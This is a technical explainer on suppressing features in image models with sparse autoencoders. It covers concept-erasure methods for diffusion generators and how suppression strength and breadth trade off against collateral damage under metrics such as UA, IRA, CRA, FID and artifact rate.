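# How the Strength of Feature Suppression in Vision Models Trades Off Against Collateral Damage

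## What does it mean to suppress a feature in an image model?

Feature suppression changes what an image model does by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. A trained model represents visual properties, such as stripes, horses or Van Gogh's style, as patterns in these numbers. Researchers who find the pattern for something unwanted, called the target concept, can weaken, delete or reverse it without changing the model's weights (the parameters fixed by training). An image or prompt that does not contain the target concept is called benign. Benign images often draw on the same patterns, so an edit strong or broad enough to remove the target concept also damages other images, while a weaker or narrower edit leaves the concept in the picture.

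People who work on image generators use suppression to stop a model from drawing nudity or imitating a particular artist, because retraining from scratch on a cleaned dataset is usually too expensive. People who work on image recognition models use it as an experiment, switching off a property to check whether the model's answer changes.

### Activations, patches and layers

An image model is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on numbers and passes the results to the next. Most current models treat the picture as a grid of patches and hold one list of numbers for each patch at every layer. This list is called an activation, and each entry in it is a neuron. An activation is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) edited a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion at layers where the grid is 16 by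 16 and each position holds 1,280 numbers, so one pass through such a layer yields 256 activations.

### Recognisers and generators

A recogniser takes an image and returns a judgement about it. The simplest kind, a classifier, returns a label. CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, returns a vector close to the vectors of captions that fit the image. Other systems use such vectors for object detection, captioning and sorting images into categories the model wasn't trained to recognise (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*).

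In a recogniser, the effect of suppressing a feature can be seen in the model's answer. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, took a photograph that a model correctly labelled "blue jay", suppressed a feature for blue feathers, and got "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. Suppression can also have a practical use. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed features in CLIP to defend it against typographic attacks, in which a written word in the image misleads the model about what the image shows.

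A text-to-image diffusion model works in the other direction, starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time until a picture remains. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser that repeatedly removes noise, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. The decoder is needed because the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image. Older Stable Diffusion models take about 50 denoising steps per image, while SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained to work in fewer steps, takes between one and four. The number of steps matters because an edit inside the denoiser may act on the same picture once or fifty times.

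Most suppression experiments use models whose denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image representation through a series of blocks, passes it through a narrow middle and enlarges it again. Some of those blocks contain cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the U-Net so that text could guide it. Cross-attention links each location in the image to the parts of the prompt relevant to it, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. These blocks are the natural place to intervene because the word "horse" begins to affect the picture there.

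Cross-attention blocks also differ to some extent in what they control. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied the four of SDXL-Turbo's eleven cross-attention blocks that most affect the image, and found that one chiefly governs composition, another adds detail and a third sets colour and style. The choice of block therefore limits what an edit can change. Newer generators have moved from U-Nets to diffusion transformers. According to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), these often process text and image together in the same attention layers. Transformers that work this way have no separate cross-attention block to edit, but they still have layers, patches and activations.

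### Why not switch off a neuron?

Setting a horse neuron to zero to suppress horses could also weaken the model's response to other objects, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle shared property that would explain this and found none, because the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Zeroing it to remove cats would also remove part of the model's response to cars.

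Olah and colleagues proposed that features are a better unit of analysis than single neurons. They define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which corresponds to a particular mixture of neurons. Features in early layers respond to edges and curves, and features in later layers respond to things like floppy ears or wheels. On this view, a single neuron is also a direction, but not necessarily a meaningful one.

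The leading explanation for why a network mixes its features across neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through only two numbers. The network kept only two features when the features occurred often, but when they were rare it kept more by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly active too.

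Some mixed neurons can be explained without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that two features can lie at right angles and still both sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Editing along one feature's direction would not affect the other feature. In true superposition it would, which is one reason suppression can damage benign images. The two cases cannot be told apart by examining neurons one at a time.

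### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a model's feature directions. The usual tool for estimating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder decides which entries are present and how strongly, and a decoder adds them up. In the form that Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use, an activation $x$ goes through

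$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are constant vectors, all learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, so $k$ limits how many features can be active on one patch. Earlier SAEs instead relied on a penalty for large values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that this penalty also shrinks the values that should stay. Training adjusts the matrices until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, usually with an extra term to revive dictionary entries that never activate.

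Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. Written out,

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e,$$

where $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, whatever the dictionary failed to capture. In the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues preferred, the dictionary has 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, and at most 160 of them are active on any patch. (They apply the SAE to the change that a block makes to the activation, and the algebra is the same.)

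SAE features appear cleaner than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues scored CLIP's neurons and SAE features by how similar the images that activate them are. The best raw neuron in each layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE features reached 1.00. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, since a raw neuron is at least slightly active on nearly every image and its score averages over all of them. Still, when people had to choose which of two sets of images was more coherent, they agreed with the score 82.8% of the time.

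A cleaner feature may not be one that a person would recognise. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard measures of SAE quality in vision and found that they do not correlate with one another or with a test of whether a verbal description of a feature predicts where it fires. A label such as "horse feature" is a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and the direction may also represent other things.

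### The edit

Stevens and colleagues set out the procedure step by step. Encode the activation, and note the reconstruction error. Change the chosen feature values, decode, and add the error back. Suppose the change consists of multiplying each chosen $z_i$ by a number $s$. Everything the edit did not touch cancels, and what remains is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} (s-1)\,z_i d_i.$$

When $s = 1$, the sum is zero and the activation is unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the features. Setting $s = 0$ removes their contribution entirely, which is called ablation. Negative values subtract more than the features contributed, so their contribution changes sign. This is called negative scaling.

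A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let the horse direction be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and the grass direction $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$. On some patch the encoder gives $z_1 = 3$ for horse and $z_2 = 5$ for grass, and the error is $(0.2, -0.1)$. The activation is then $3(1,0) + 5(0.6,0.8) + (0.2,-0.1) = (6.2, 3.9)$. Scaling only the horse feature gives:

| $s$ | What the horse feature now contributes | Edited activation $x'$ |
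|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (6.2, 3.9) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | (4.7, 3.9) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3.2, 3.9) |
| −1 | (−3, 0) | (0.2, 3.9) |
| −3 | (−9, 0) | (−5.8, 3.9) |

After ablation, the first coordinate is still 3.2. The grass feature supplies 3.0 of this because its direction partly overlaps with the horse direction, and the error supplies the other 0.2. Ablation removes only the horse feature's contribution along that direction. At $s = -1$, the edit also cancels the grass feature's contribution, and at $s = -3$, it moves the activation to a point that ordinary pictures may never produce.

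An SAE trained without labels may spread a concept over many features, as Cassano and colleagues observe. Ablating the few that a researcher has identified for "horse" then leaves part of the concept intact. Pushing those features below zero is an attempt to counteract the rest.

### Strength and breadth

The strength of an edit is how far it moves the activation along the chosen features. It is set by $s$ in the equation above, and the distance for one feature is $|s-1|\,z_i$ when $d_i$ has length one. The edit therefore moves a patch's activation a long way if the horse feature is strongly active there, and not at all if the feature is zero.

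Some methods lack this property. Surkov and colleagues add or subtract a fixed multiple of the decoder direction on every patch inside a mask, whether or not the feature was active there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, do the same in diffusion transformers and measure the push as a fraction of the typical activation length at that denoising step, so a strength of 0.15 means 15% of that length. Pach and colleagues overwrite the feature's value with a chosen constant on every patch.

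For this reason, published multipliers need careful interpretation. Cywiński and Deja multiply $z_i$ by a negative number and by the feature's average activation on images of the target concept. A multiplier of −5 would amount to $s = -2$ on a feature that averages 0.4, but to a different $s$ on a feature with a different average. Accounts of the method also differ on the error term. Cywiński and Deja state that they preserve it, while Cassano and colleagues write the same edit without it. Omitting the term changes the activation even at $s = 1$.

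The breadth of an edit is how many features, image patches, layers and denoising steps it covers. Cywiński and Deja edit the features that score above a threshold for the target concept, but only on patches where those features are more active than average. They do this in one block at every denoising step. Xu and colleagues also edit one layer at every step, but they edit a single feature and only within the outline of one object.

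Strength and breadth are separate settings, but their effects add up in the same activation. Ablating ten features with roughly similar directions can change a patch's activation as much as scaling one feature well below zero, and a modest change at each of fifty steps may have more effect than a large change at one step.

Cassano and colleagues tested two methods of removing horses from Stable Diffusion: the method of Cywiński and Deja, and SAEmnesia, a successor that trains its SAE to tie each concept to a single feature. With either method, weak multipliers failed to erase the horse completely and large negative ones left severe visual artifacts.

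Increasing the strength of an edit does not always increase its effect. In one example, Xu and colleagues added a feature, rather than suppressing one, to try to turn a dress red. Doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to the request and nearly doubled the change in the rest of the image.

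## How are suppression and collateral damage measured?

Judging an edit requires measuring at least how much of the target concept survives and how much else has changed. Neither is simple to measure, because a person or another model has to decide what each image shows. Researchers who edit image generators mostly use a classifier for this. Those who use sparse autoencoders usually test on one benchmark, UnlearnCanvas.

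### UnlearnCanvas and its three accuracies

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a dataset in which every image is labelled with an object and an artistic style. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, cats, sandwiches and waterfalls, and used a commercial service to redraw every photograph in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images so that it could draw any of the objects in any of the styles, and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. Later work with sparse autoencoders uses 50 of the styles.

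UnlearnCanvas uses artificial styles because they are easier to tell apart than real painting styles. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator and a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, the classifier recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of the generated images. On UnlearnCanvas, it recognised 98%. So if the classifier cannot find a style after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. However, the test is narrow because the model has learned from a small and unusually tidy dataset.

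Each test prompt has the form "An image of {object} in {style} style". With 20 objects, 50 styles and one image per pair there are 1,000 images, and if the target is horses, 50 of them are target images and 950 are benign. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, writes out the three standard scores for this layout. Let $\tilde{x}_{o,s}$ be the edited model's image of object $o$ in style $s$, let $c$ be the target object, and let $f_{\text{obj}}$ and $f_{\text{sty}}$ be the two classifiers. Then

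$$\text{UA} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{obj}}(\tilde{x}_{c,s}) \neq c\big],$$

$$\text{IRA} = \frac{1}{950}\sum_{o \neq c,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{obj}}(\tilde{x}_{o,s}) = o\big], \qquad \text{CRA} = \frac{1}{950}\sum_{o \neq c,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{sty}}(\tilde{x}_{o,s}) = s\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of target images that the classifier no longer recognises as the target. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of benign images in which it still recognises the right object, and cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share in which it still recognises the right style. If the target is a style, objects and styles swap places. Papers usually report the scores as percentages, often with their average.

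Two edits can have similar UA but cause very different amounts of collateral damage. Zhang and colleagues tested ESD, which fine-tunes a generator's weights to steer it away from the target, and UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention weights using a formula. On styles, their UA is almost the same, at 98.58% for ESD and 98.40% for UCE. But ESD has an IRA of 80.97% and a CRA of 93.96%, compared with 60.22% and 47.71% for UCE.

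### What a classifier can miss

UA counts any failure to recognize the target as a success, so an empty meadow where the horse used to be scores the same as a grey smear across the whole picture. IRA and CRA, as defined above, use only benign images, so none of the three scores measures damage to the harmless parts of a target image, such as the meadow, the sky and the style.

An edit that turns every target image into noise and leaves all other images unchanged would score 100 on UA, IRA and CRA, provided that the classifier never labels noise "horse" and makes no mistakes on the unchanged images. Its average would also be 100, even though it destroyed every target image.

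Real edits sometimes come close to this. After ESD had removed an object, the classifier tended to label the images "sea" or "trees". Zhang and colleagues found no identifiable object in them, only textures resembling waves and trees, yet each of these images counted towards UA. The exception was when ESD removed the sea itself. UA was then low because the leftover texture still looked like waves.

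The classifier can also understate how well an edit worked. It has to choose one of 20 labels even for a picture with no object in it. If it picked at random, it would choose the target one time in 20, so a perfect removal would score a UA of only 95%. Cywiński and Deja encountered this problem when they tested their method, SAeUron, with prompts designed to defeat it. Once no object was left, the classifier's answers became largely random, and it often labeled pictures as the target when they did not contain it.

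A forgetting rate means little without the rate before the edit, because even an unedited model rarely scores zero. Xiahou and colleagues report a forgetting success rate, the share of images in which a detector does not find the target. This is the same measure as UA, but with different prompts and detectors. Their unedited SDXL-Turbo, which generates images in one step, already scores 17.80% on average over four concepts. Most of that comes from Van Gogh's style, which the detector could not find in 57.68% of the images meant to have it.

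The measured rate of suppression also depends on the detector. Xiahou and colleagues also applied a test based on CLIP, which counts Van Gogh's style as present if the image is closer to the phrase "van gogh style" than to an empty phrase. After UCE had edited SDXL-Turbo, their main detector found no Van Gogh style in 90.00% of the one-step images, while the CLIP test still found it in 60.80%. The CLIP test is crude, since almost any painting might be closer to a phrase about painting than to an empty one. Still, the gap is wide enough to leave the real rate of suppression quite uncertain.

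### Artifact rate

Cassano and colleagues added the artifact rate (AR), which measures how often edits ruin images. They used Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, to classify each image on which an edit had acted as good or bad. Their instructions define a bad image as one that has a large blank patch that doesn't match the surrounding style, is mostly a single colour, or shows a ghostly silhouette on a flat background. The AR is the percentage of images that the model classifies as bad. This definition covers little beyond the damage that edits with sparse autoencoders tend to cause, so the AR would probably miss other defects, such as a dog with six legs.

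They then put the artifact rate into the average as a fourth term:

$$\text{Global average} = \frac{\text{UA} + \text{IRA} + \text{CRA} + (100 - \text{AR})}{4}.$$

An edit with perfect scores on the first three measures and an artifact rate of 57, the rate that Cassano and colleagues measured for SAeUron, averages $(100 + 100 + 100 + 43)/4 = 85.75$ instead of 100. Including the artifact rate therefore makes the average a modestly better measure. The imaginary edit that turns every target image into noise has an artifact rate of 100 and still averages 75, which is more than the 72.47 that SAeUron itself gets on this formula. Because good scores offset bad ones in an average, the artifact rate is more useful on its own, next to UA.

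A machine's verdict on picture quality also needs checking against people's. For 150 images, Cassano and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with the majority vote of 18 human raters:

| Images | Humans: share with artifacts | Model: share with artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Edited with SAEmnesia | 90.7% | 39.5% |
| Edited by replacing patches | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Humans and the model ranked the three groups the same way. But the model missed more than half of the damage that people saw in the SAEmnesia images, and it found some in unedited images where people saw none. Its artifact rates may be good enough for ranking methods whose results differ widely, but they can be badly off as estimates of how many images a person would reject.

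### FID and its two reference sets

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images without deciding what any single image shows. Each image goes through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the researcher keeps the vector that the network computes near its end. Each set of images thus becomes a cloud of vectors with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the cloud's spread. The distance between the clouds is

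$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

It is zero when the means and covariances agree, and it grows as the clouds drift apart or differ in shape.

The score then depends on the second set of images. Some researchers use real photographs. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares edited models' images with 40,504 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The unedited model's FID against these photographs is well above zero, so an edited model can beat it, and most of the methods tested matched or beat it. This is weak evidence that the edits did no harm, because an edited model's images can differ greatly from the original model's and still be just as close to the photographs as a group.

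Other researchers compare the edited model's images with the same model's images from before the edit. Xiahou and colleagues use benign prompts, and Baker uses all 1,000 UnlearnCanvas prompts. An edit that does nothing scores zero, and any change raises the score, even a harmless one such as a different but equally good background. Baker notes that this version measures how much the edit changes the images, not how realistic they are. An FID of 15 against photographs and an FID of 15 against the model's own earlier images therefore measure different things, and methods should not be ranked by comparing one kind of score with the other.

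The result also depends on which of the edited model's images are compared, so an FID from one group of images cannot replace a check of another. When Cassano and colleagues tested the removal of nudity, the FID they list for SAEmnesia was 14.72, close to the unedited model's 14.04, but the artifact rate on the images where the edit had acted was 98%.

FID also depends on the number of images and tends to be higher for small sets. Xiahou and colleagues generated five images per prompt in their main experiments on SDXL-Turbo and one per prompt in most others. When removing nudity, their method has an FID between 36 and 39 in the main experiments and 89.80 in a later one with a single image per prompt. Other settings may also have differed, but the gap is large enough that results from the two groups of experiments can't safely be compared.

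With that caution, their reproduction of SAeUron shows why one needs both numbers. They ran it on three generators, for four targets (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes), and measured FID on benign prompts against each generator's own unedited images:

| Generator | Denoising steps | Images per prompt | Average forgetting rate | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50 | 1 | 97.40% | 266.78 |
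| SDXL | 30 | 1 | 42.10% | 47.38 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 5 | 22.86% | 27.79 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 5 | 43.68% | 27.85 |

Together, the forgetting rates and FIDs suggest that the edit removed the targets along with much of everything else on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and left most of the targets in place on SDXL-Turbo. Judged by forgetting rate alone, the method would look excellent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and poor on SDXL-Turbo, and judged by FID alone, it would look the opposite. The small sets cannot explain an FID of 266.78, since other methods tested the same way on the same model averaged between 65 and 87.

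These figures come from a competitor and may reflect a poor choice of strength more than a limit of the method. Cywiński and Deja reported an FID of 61.43 on UnlearnCanvas with strengths they had tuned themselves. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such disputes with a software library that runs twelve published methods under the same nine metrics. They say that differing evaluation practices had hidden large trade-offs between accuracy and image quality.

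### Scores computed from features

All the measures so far are based on finished pictures. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept can be missing from a model's outputs without having been removed from the model. Xiahou and colleagues therefore proposed two scores based on internal features. They run the model before and after the edit and encode its activations with the same sparse autoencoder.

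The Feature Overlap (FO) score uses the $K$ most active features, with $K = 20$ in their experiments. Let $r_c$ be the share of these features that stay in the top $K$ after the edit on prompts containing the target, and let $r_{\neg c}$ be the same share on benign prompts. A good edit changes the leading features for the target and keeps those for everything else, so

$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1 - r_c) + r_{\neg c}}{2}.$$

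The Feature Activation Correlation (FAC) score has the same form but accounts for how strongly features fire. It replaces each $r$ with the cosine similarity between the average feature activations before and after the edit. This similarity is 1 when the two sets of activations are proportional and 0 when they have no active features in common.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and in both of them 0.5 is ambiguous. In a model that nobody has touched, every leading feature stays where it was, so $r_c = r_{\neg c} = 1$ and FO is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. In a model whose leading features have all changed, for target and benign prompts alike, $r_c = r_{\neg c} = 0$ and FO is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. The same thing happens further up the scale:

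| Edit | $r_c$ | $r_{\neg c}$ | FO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Every leading feature changes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Weak but clean | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Strong but destructive | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Ideal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

This ambiguity affects published results. UCE has an average FO of 0.57, and ConceptPrune, which zeroes neurons associated with the target, has 0.58. Xiahou and colleagues attribute UCE's score to its changing little overall, and ConceptPrune's to its disturbing benign features. Both explanations may be right, but the scores are not evidence for them, because the two cases can produce the same average. Authors should report $r_c$ and $r_{\neg c}$ separately.

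ESD scores near the top of the scale for parachutes, with an FO of 0.93 and a FAC of 0.97, but its pictures are distorted and abstract, and Xiahou and colleagues say they do not know why. They also warn that scores computed in a sparse autoencoder's feature space may favour methods built on sparse autoencoders, as theirs is. They could not apply the scores to SAeUron, which acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. For now, FO and FAC are best treated as diagnostics alongside the pictures.

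### Controls

A number for damage tells us something about an edit only if the edit caused the damage. Several controls help to establish this.

The simplest method is to generate each image twice from the same prompt and random seed, once with the edit and once without. The seed sets the starting noise, so different seeds give different pictures even without the edit. If the seed stays fixed, any difference comes from the edit. Baker does this for all 1,000 prompts, but with only one seed per prompt, so the results don't show how much they would vary with other seeds. Cywiński and Deja average their main results over five seeds.

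Another control is to attach the sparse autoencoder without changing any features. This measures any damage caused by the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone. Cywiński and Deja's two autoencoders leave 18.1% and 19.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a method that does not add this error back may degrade the image even without suppression. Baker's method keeps the error, so it avoids this problem.

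A study should also test random features, because pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction will spoil its pictures. To show that the chosen features matter, a researcher has to push equally far along randomly chosen features and compare the results. Shi, Wei and colleagues, in a study with a different aim, shuffle the values they had given to their selected features and assign them to an equal number of other features.

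"Equally far" needs some care. If the decoder directions $d_i$ have length one and the edit adds $a_i d_i$ for each chosen feature, the squared distance that the activation moves is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The same values therefore give the same distance only if the two sets of directions overlap to the same degree. Features for one concept may well point in similar directions, which random ones mostly don't, so the researcher should measure the distance and rescale the random push to match.

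Using the same multiplier for both sets would be much worse. Cywiński and Deja's autoencoders have 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active on a typical patch, so a feature picked at random is active on roughly 0.16% of patches. The random edit would do almost nothing, and the chosen features would look powerful merely because they were active.

Finally, people should look at the images, and the answers they can choose from affect the results. In a second study, Cassano and colleagues asked raters to choose between two edited images or call both bad. Raters called both bad in 231 of 1,183 judgements. A forced choice would have counted these as preferences for one method, even though both had failed.

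### Benign images that resemble the target

Few of the objects in UnlearnCanvas are closely related. Someone who removes horses can check the effect on dogs, bears, towers and sandwiches, but not on zebras or donkeys. IRA also dilutes damage to related objects because it averages over all 19 remaining objects. If removing cats destroyed every picture of a dog and left the other 18 objects untouched, IRA would still be $18/19$, or 94.7%.

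In Zhang and colleagues' data, the measured collateral damage depends heavily on which benign images are tested. In a harder version of their test, the target is a combination, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, and a good edit should leave intact both cats in Van Gogh's style and dogs in Picasso's. ESD kept 84.38% accuracy on unrelated prompts, but only 4.88% on other objects in the same style and 14.72% on the same object in other styles.

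Several newer benchmarks include such neighbours by design, but define them differently. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts, spanning celebrities, artists' styles, intellectual property and unsafe content. It rates methods from six perspectives and includes a measure of "pinpoint-ness", or how precisely a method removes only the target. No method performed best from every perspective.

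*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced EraseBench, which sorts neighbours by their relation to the target. To test visual similarity, the tester erases "cat" and synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby", then asks the model for tigers and cheetahs. To test shared categories, the tester erases "goldfish" and asks for guppies and koi. Other sets cover related art styles and concepts that commonly occur in pairs. Sorting by relation shows whether an edit spreads to things that look like the target or to things related to it in other ways.

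*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) instead uses a hierarchy of concepts, running from vehicle to car to red car. It tests how erasure affects neighbouring concepts, whether the target survives in a more specific form, and whether attributes leak into other parts of the picture. The hierarchy highlights a problem that the other designs can overlook, which is that researchers must define the target's boundaries before they can call a change collateral damage. If the target is "car", a red car is part of it but a bus is not.

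EMMA is the broadest of these benchmarks. Wei and colleagues cover 206 concepts (79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content) and use 13 metrics. They test suppression with prompts that name the target and with prompts that only describe it. They score retention once on 10 to 15 random concepts and once on the five concepts most similar to the target, usually from the same domain. The gap between these two scores is perhaps the most useful number in the benchmark, because it separates general degradation from damage close to the target. Most methods did worse on the similar concepts. However, ChatGPT chose those concepts, and the features inside an image generator may overlap in ways that don't match its choices.

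### Why a curve says more than a point

Most published tables give one row per method, at a single chosen strength. For SAeUron, that row averages results for 20 objects, and Cywiński and Deja tuned the multiplier separately for each one, from −1 for flames and jellyfish to −30 for cats and frogs. The average doesn't show how collateral damage would change if the edits were slightly weaker or stronger.

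The choice of strength can affect which feature-selection method looks better. Baker compared several methods, first at a strength set by an automatic rule and then at the best strength found by a search, with each method's selected features unchanged. Under the automatic rule, Baker's own method and an alternative called Optimal Sparse Probing had nearly equal UAs of 0.676 and 0.678. After the search, Baker's method scored 0.827 and Optimal Sparse Probing scored 0.615.

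Combining suppression and damage in one number does not help much. Baker averages UA and IRA, arguing that either one alone is easy to game, since noise maximises UA and doing nothing maximises IRA. But doing nothing also gives an average of about 0.5. A method called CASL averaged 0.503 at one strength and 0.502 at another, even though its damage, measured by FID, nearly halved from 89.7 to 48.5.

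The alternative is to run each method at many strengths, on the same prompts and seeds, and plot damage against suppression. This avoids comparing methods by their multipliers, which are not comparable. A method is better over the whole range if its curve shows less damage at every level of suppression. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much suppression the user needs. The plot should also include an unedited run, which is where every curve starts.

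Cassano and colleagues give a small example for breadth. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the patches that contain the object and overwrites them with other patches from the same image. They varied the margin around the detected patches, using SAeUron's autoencoder:

| Patches overwritten | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected patches only | 49.12% | 95.57% | 97.95% |
| With a margin of one patch | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% |
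| With a margin of two patches | 88.82% | 84.57% | 84.01% |

Adding the first patch of margin raises UA by 36 points and lowers IRA by 14 points and CRA by 11. Adding the second raises UA by about 3 points, which is less than the uncertainty of 4 to 6 points that Cassano and colleagues give for these figures. Most of the gain and most of the loss come with the first patch, which a single row could not have shown.

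Anyone who picks a point on the curve should use one set of prompts to choose it and another to report its results. Baker acknowledges that the two sets were only partly separate. The prompts used in the search were worded differently from the test prompts but covered the same 50 styles, which gave the tuned strengths an advantage over the automatic ones.

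## Why does suppressing one thing damage images that do not contain it?

An edit meant to suppress horses can damage a picture of a sandwich only if it changes some activation while the model draws the sandwich. This usually happens because the features chosen for horses also fire on something in the sandwich picture. Suppressing them then also changes other features whose decoder directions overlap with theirs, and later layers may respond badly to activations unlike any in training.

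### Features that serve more than one thing

SAE training encourages features to serve several concepts. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, and one fur feature shared by cats, dogs and bears uses fewer of them than three separate features would. The limit on active features per patch also favours merging properties that usually occur together. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that the usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and does nothing to keep concepts apart. They regard shared features as a key cause of collateral damage. In one of their examples, removing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also degraded flowers in cartoon style.

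How widely a feature is shared depends partly on its layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand, 200 per layer, in three image-recognition transformers. Features in early layers mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and lines, and features in later layers to objects and their parts. One feature in the first layer fires on L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid. Others in an early layer each respond to curves at one angle, and together they cover every angle. A feature in a later layer fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

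Suppressing a corner feature because it is active on trucks would also affect windows, books and picture frames. A forehead feature might rank high for dogs, but cats and horses have foreheads too. Later-layer features for whole objects look like safer targets, at least in recognisers. Generators may not follow the same order from parts to whole objects, since they turn a prompt into a picture and their blocks have different functions.

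Some evidence from image generators suggests that features selected for an object encode its textures and parts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi and colleagues took models from which a concept had been erased and tried to restore it by adding features that the original model used for it. When this failed for cats, the images often showed fur filling the frame, or an eye and a nose at the edge. Failed attempts at trucks produced box-shaped buildings, billboards, or piles of pipes and wheels. They caution that these failures don't prove that the features encode only texture. Still, if features selected for cats can produce fur without a cat, suppressing them is likely to affect other furry animals.

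### The expected damage from one feature

A short calculation shows how much a shared feature matters. Suppose an edit multiplies one feature by $s$ and keeps the reconstruction error, and the decoder direction $d$ has length one. A patch on which the feature has activation $z$ then moves by $(s-1)\,z\,d$, so the squared distance is $(s-1)^2 z^2$. Patches on which the feature is off do not move. Let $p$ be the share of benign patches on which the feature fires, and let $m$ be the average of $z^2$ over those patches. The average of $z^2$ over all benign patches is $p \cdot m + (1-p) \cdot 0$, which gives

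$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 = (s-1)^2 \, p \, m.$$

For a feature that fires on 2% of benign patches with a mean square of 4, $p\,m$ is 0.08:

| $s$ | $(s-1)^2$ | Expected squared change on benign patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| −5 | 36 | 2.88 |

Negative scaling at −5 therefore moves benign activations 36 times as far, in squared distance, as ablation does.

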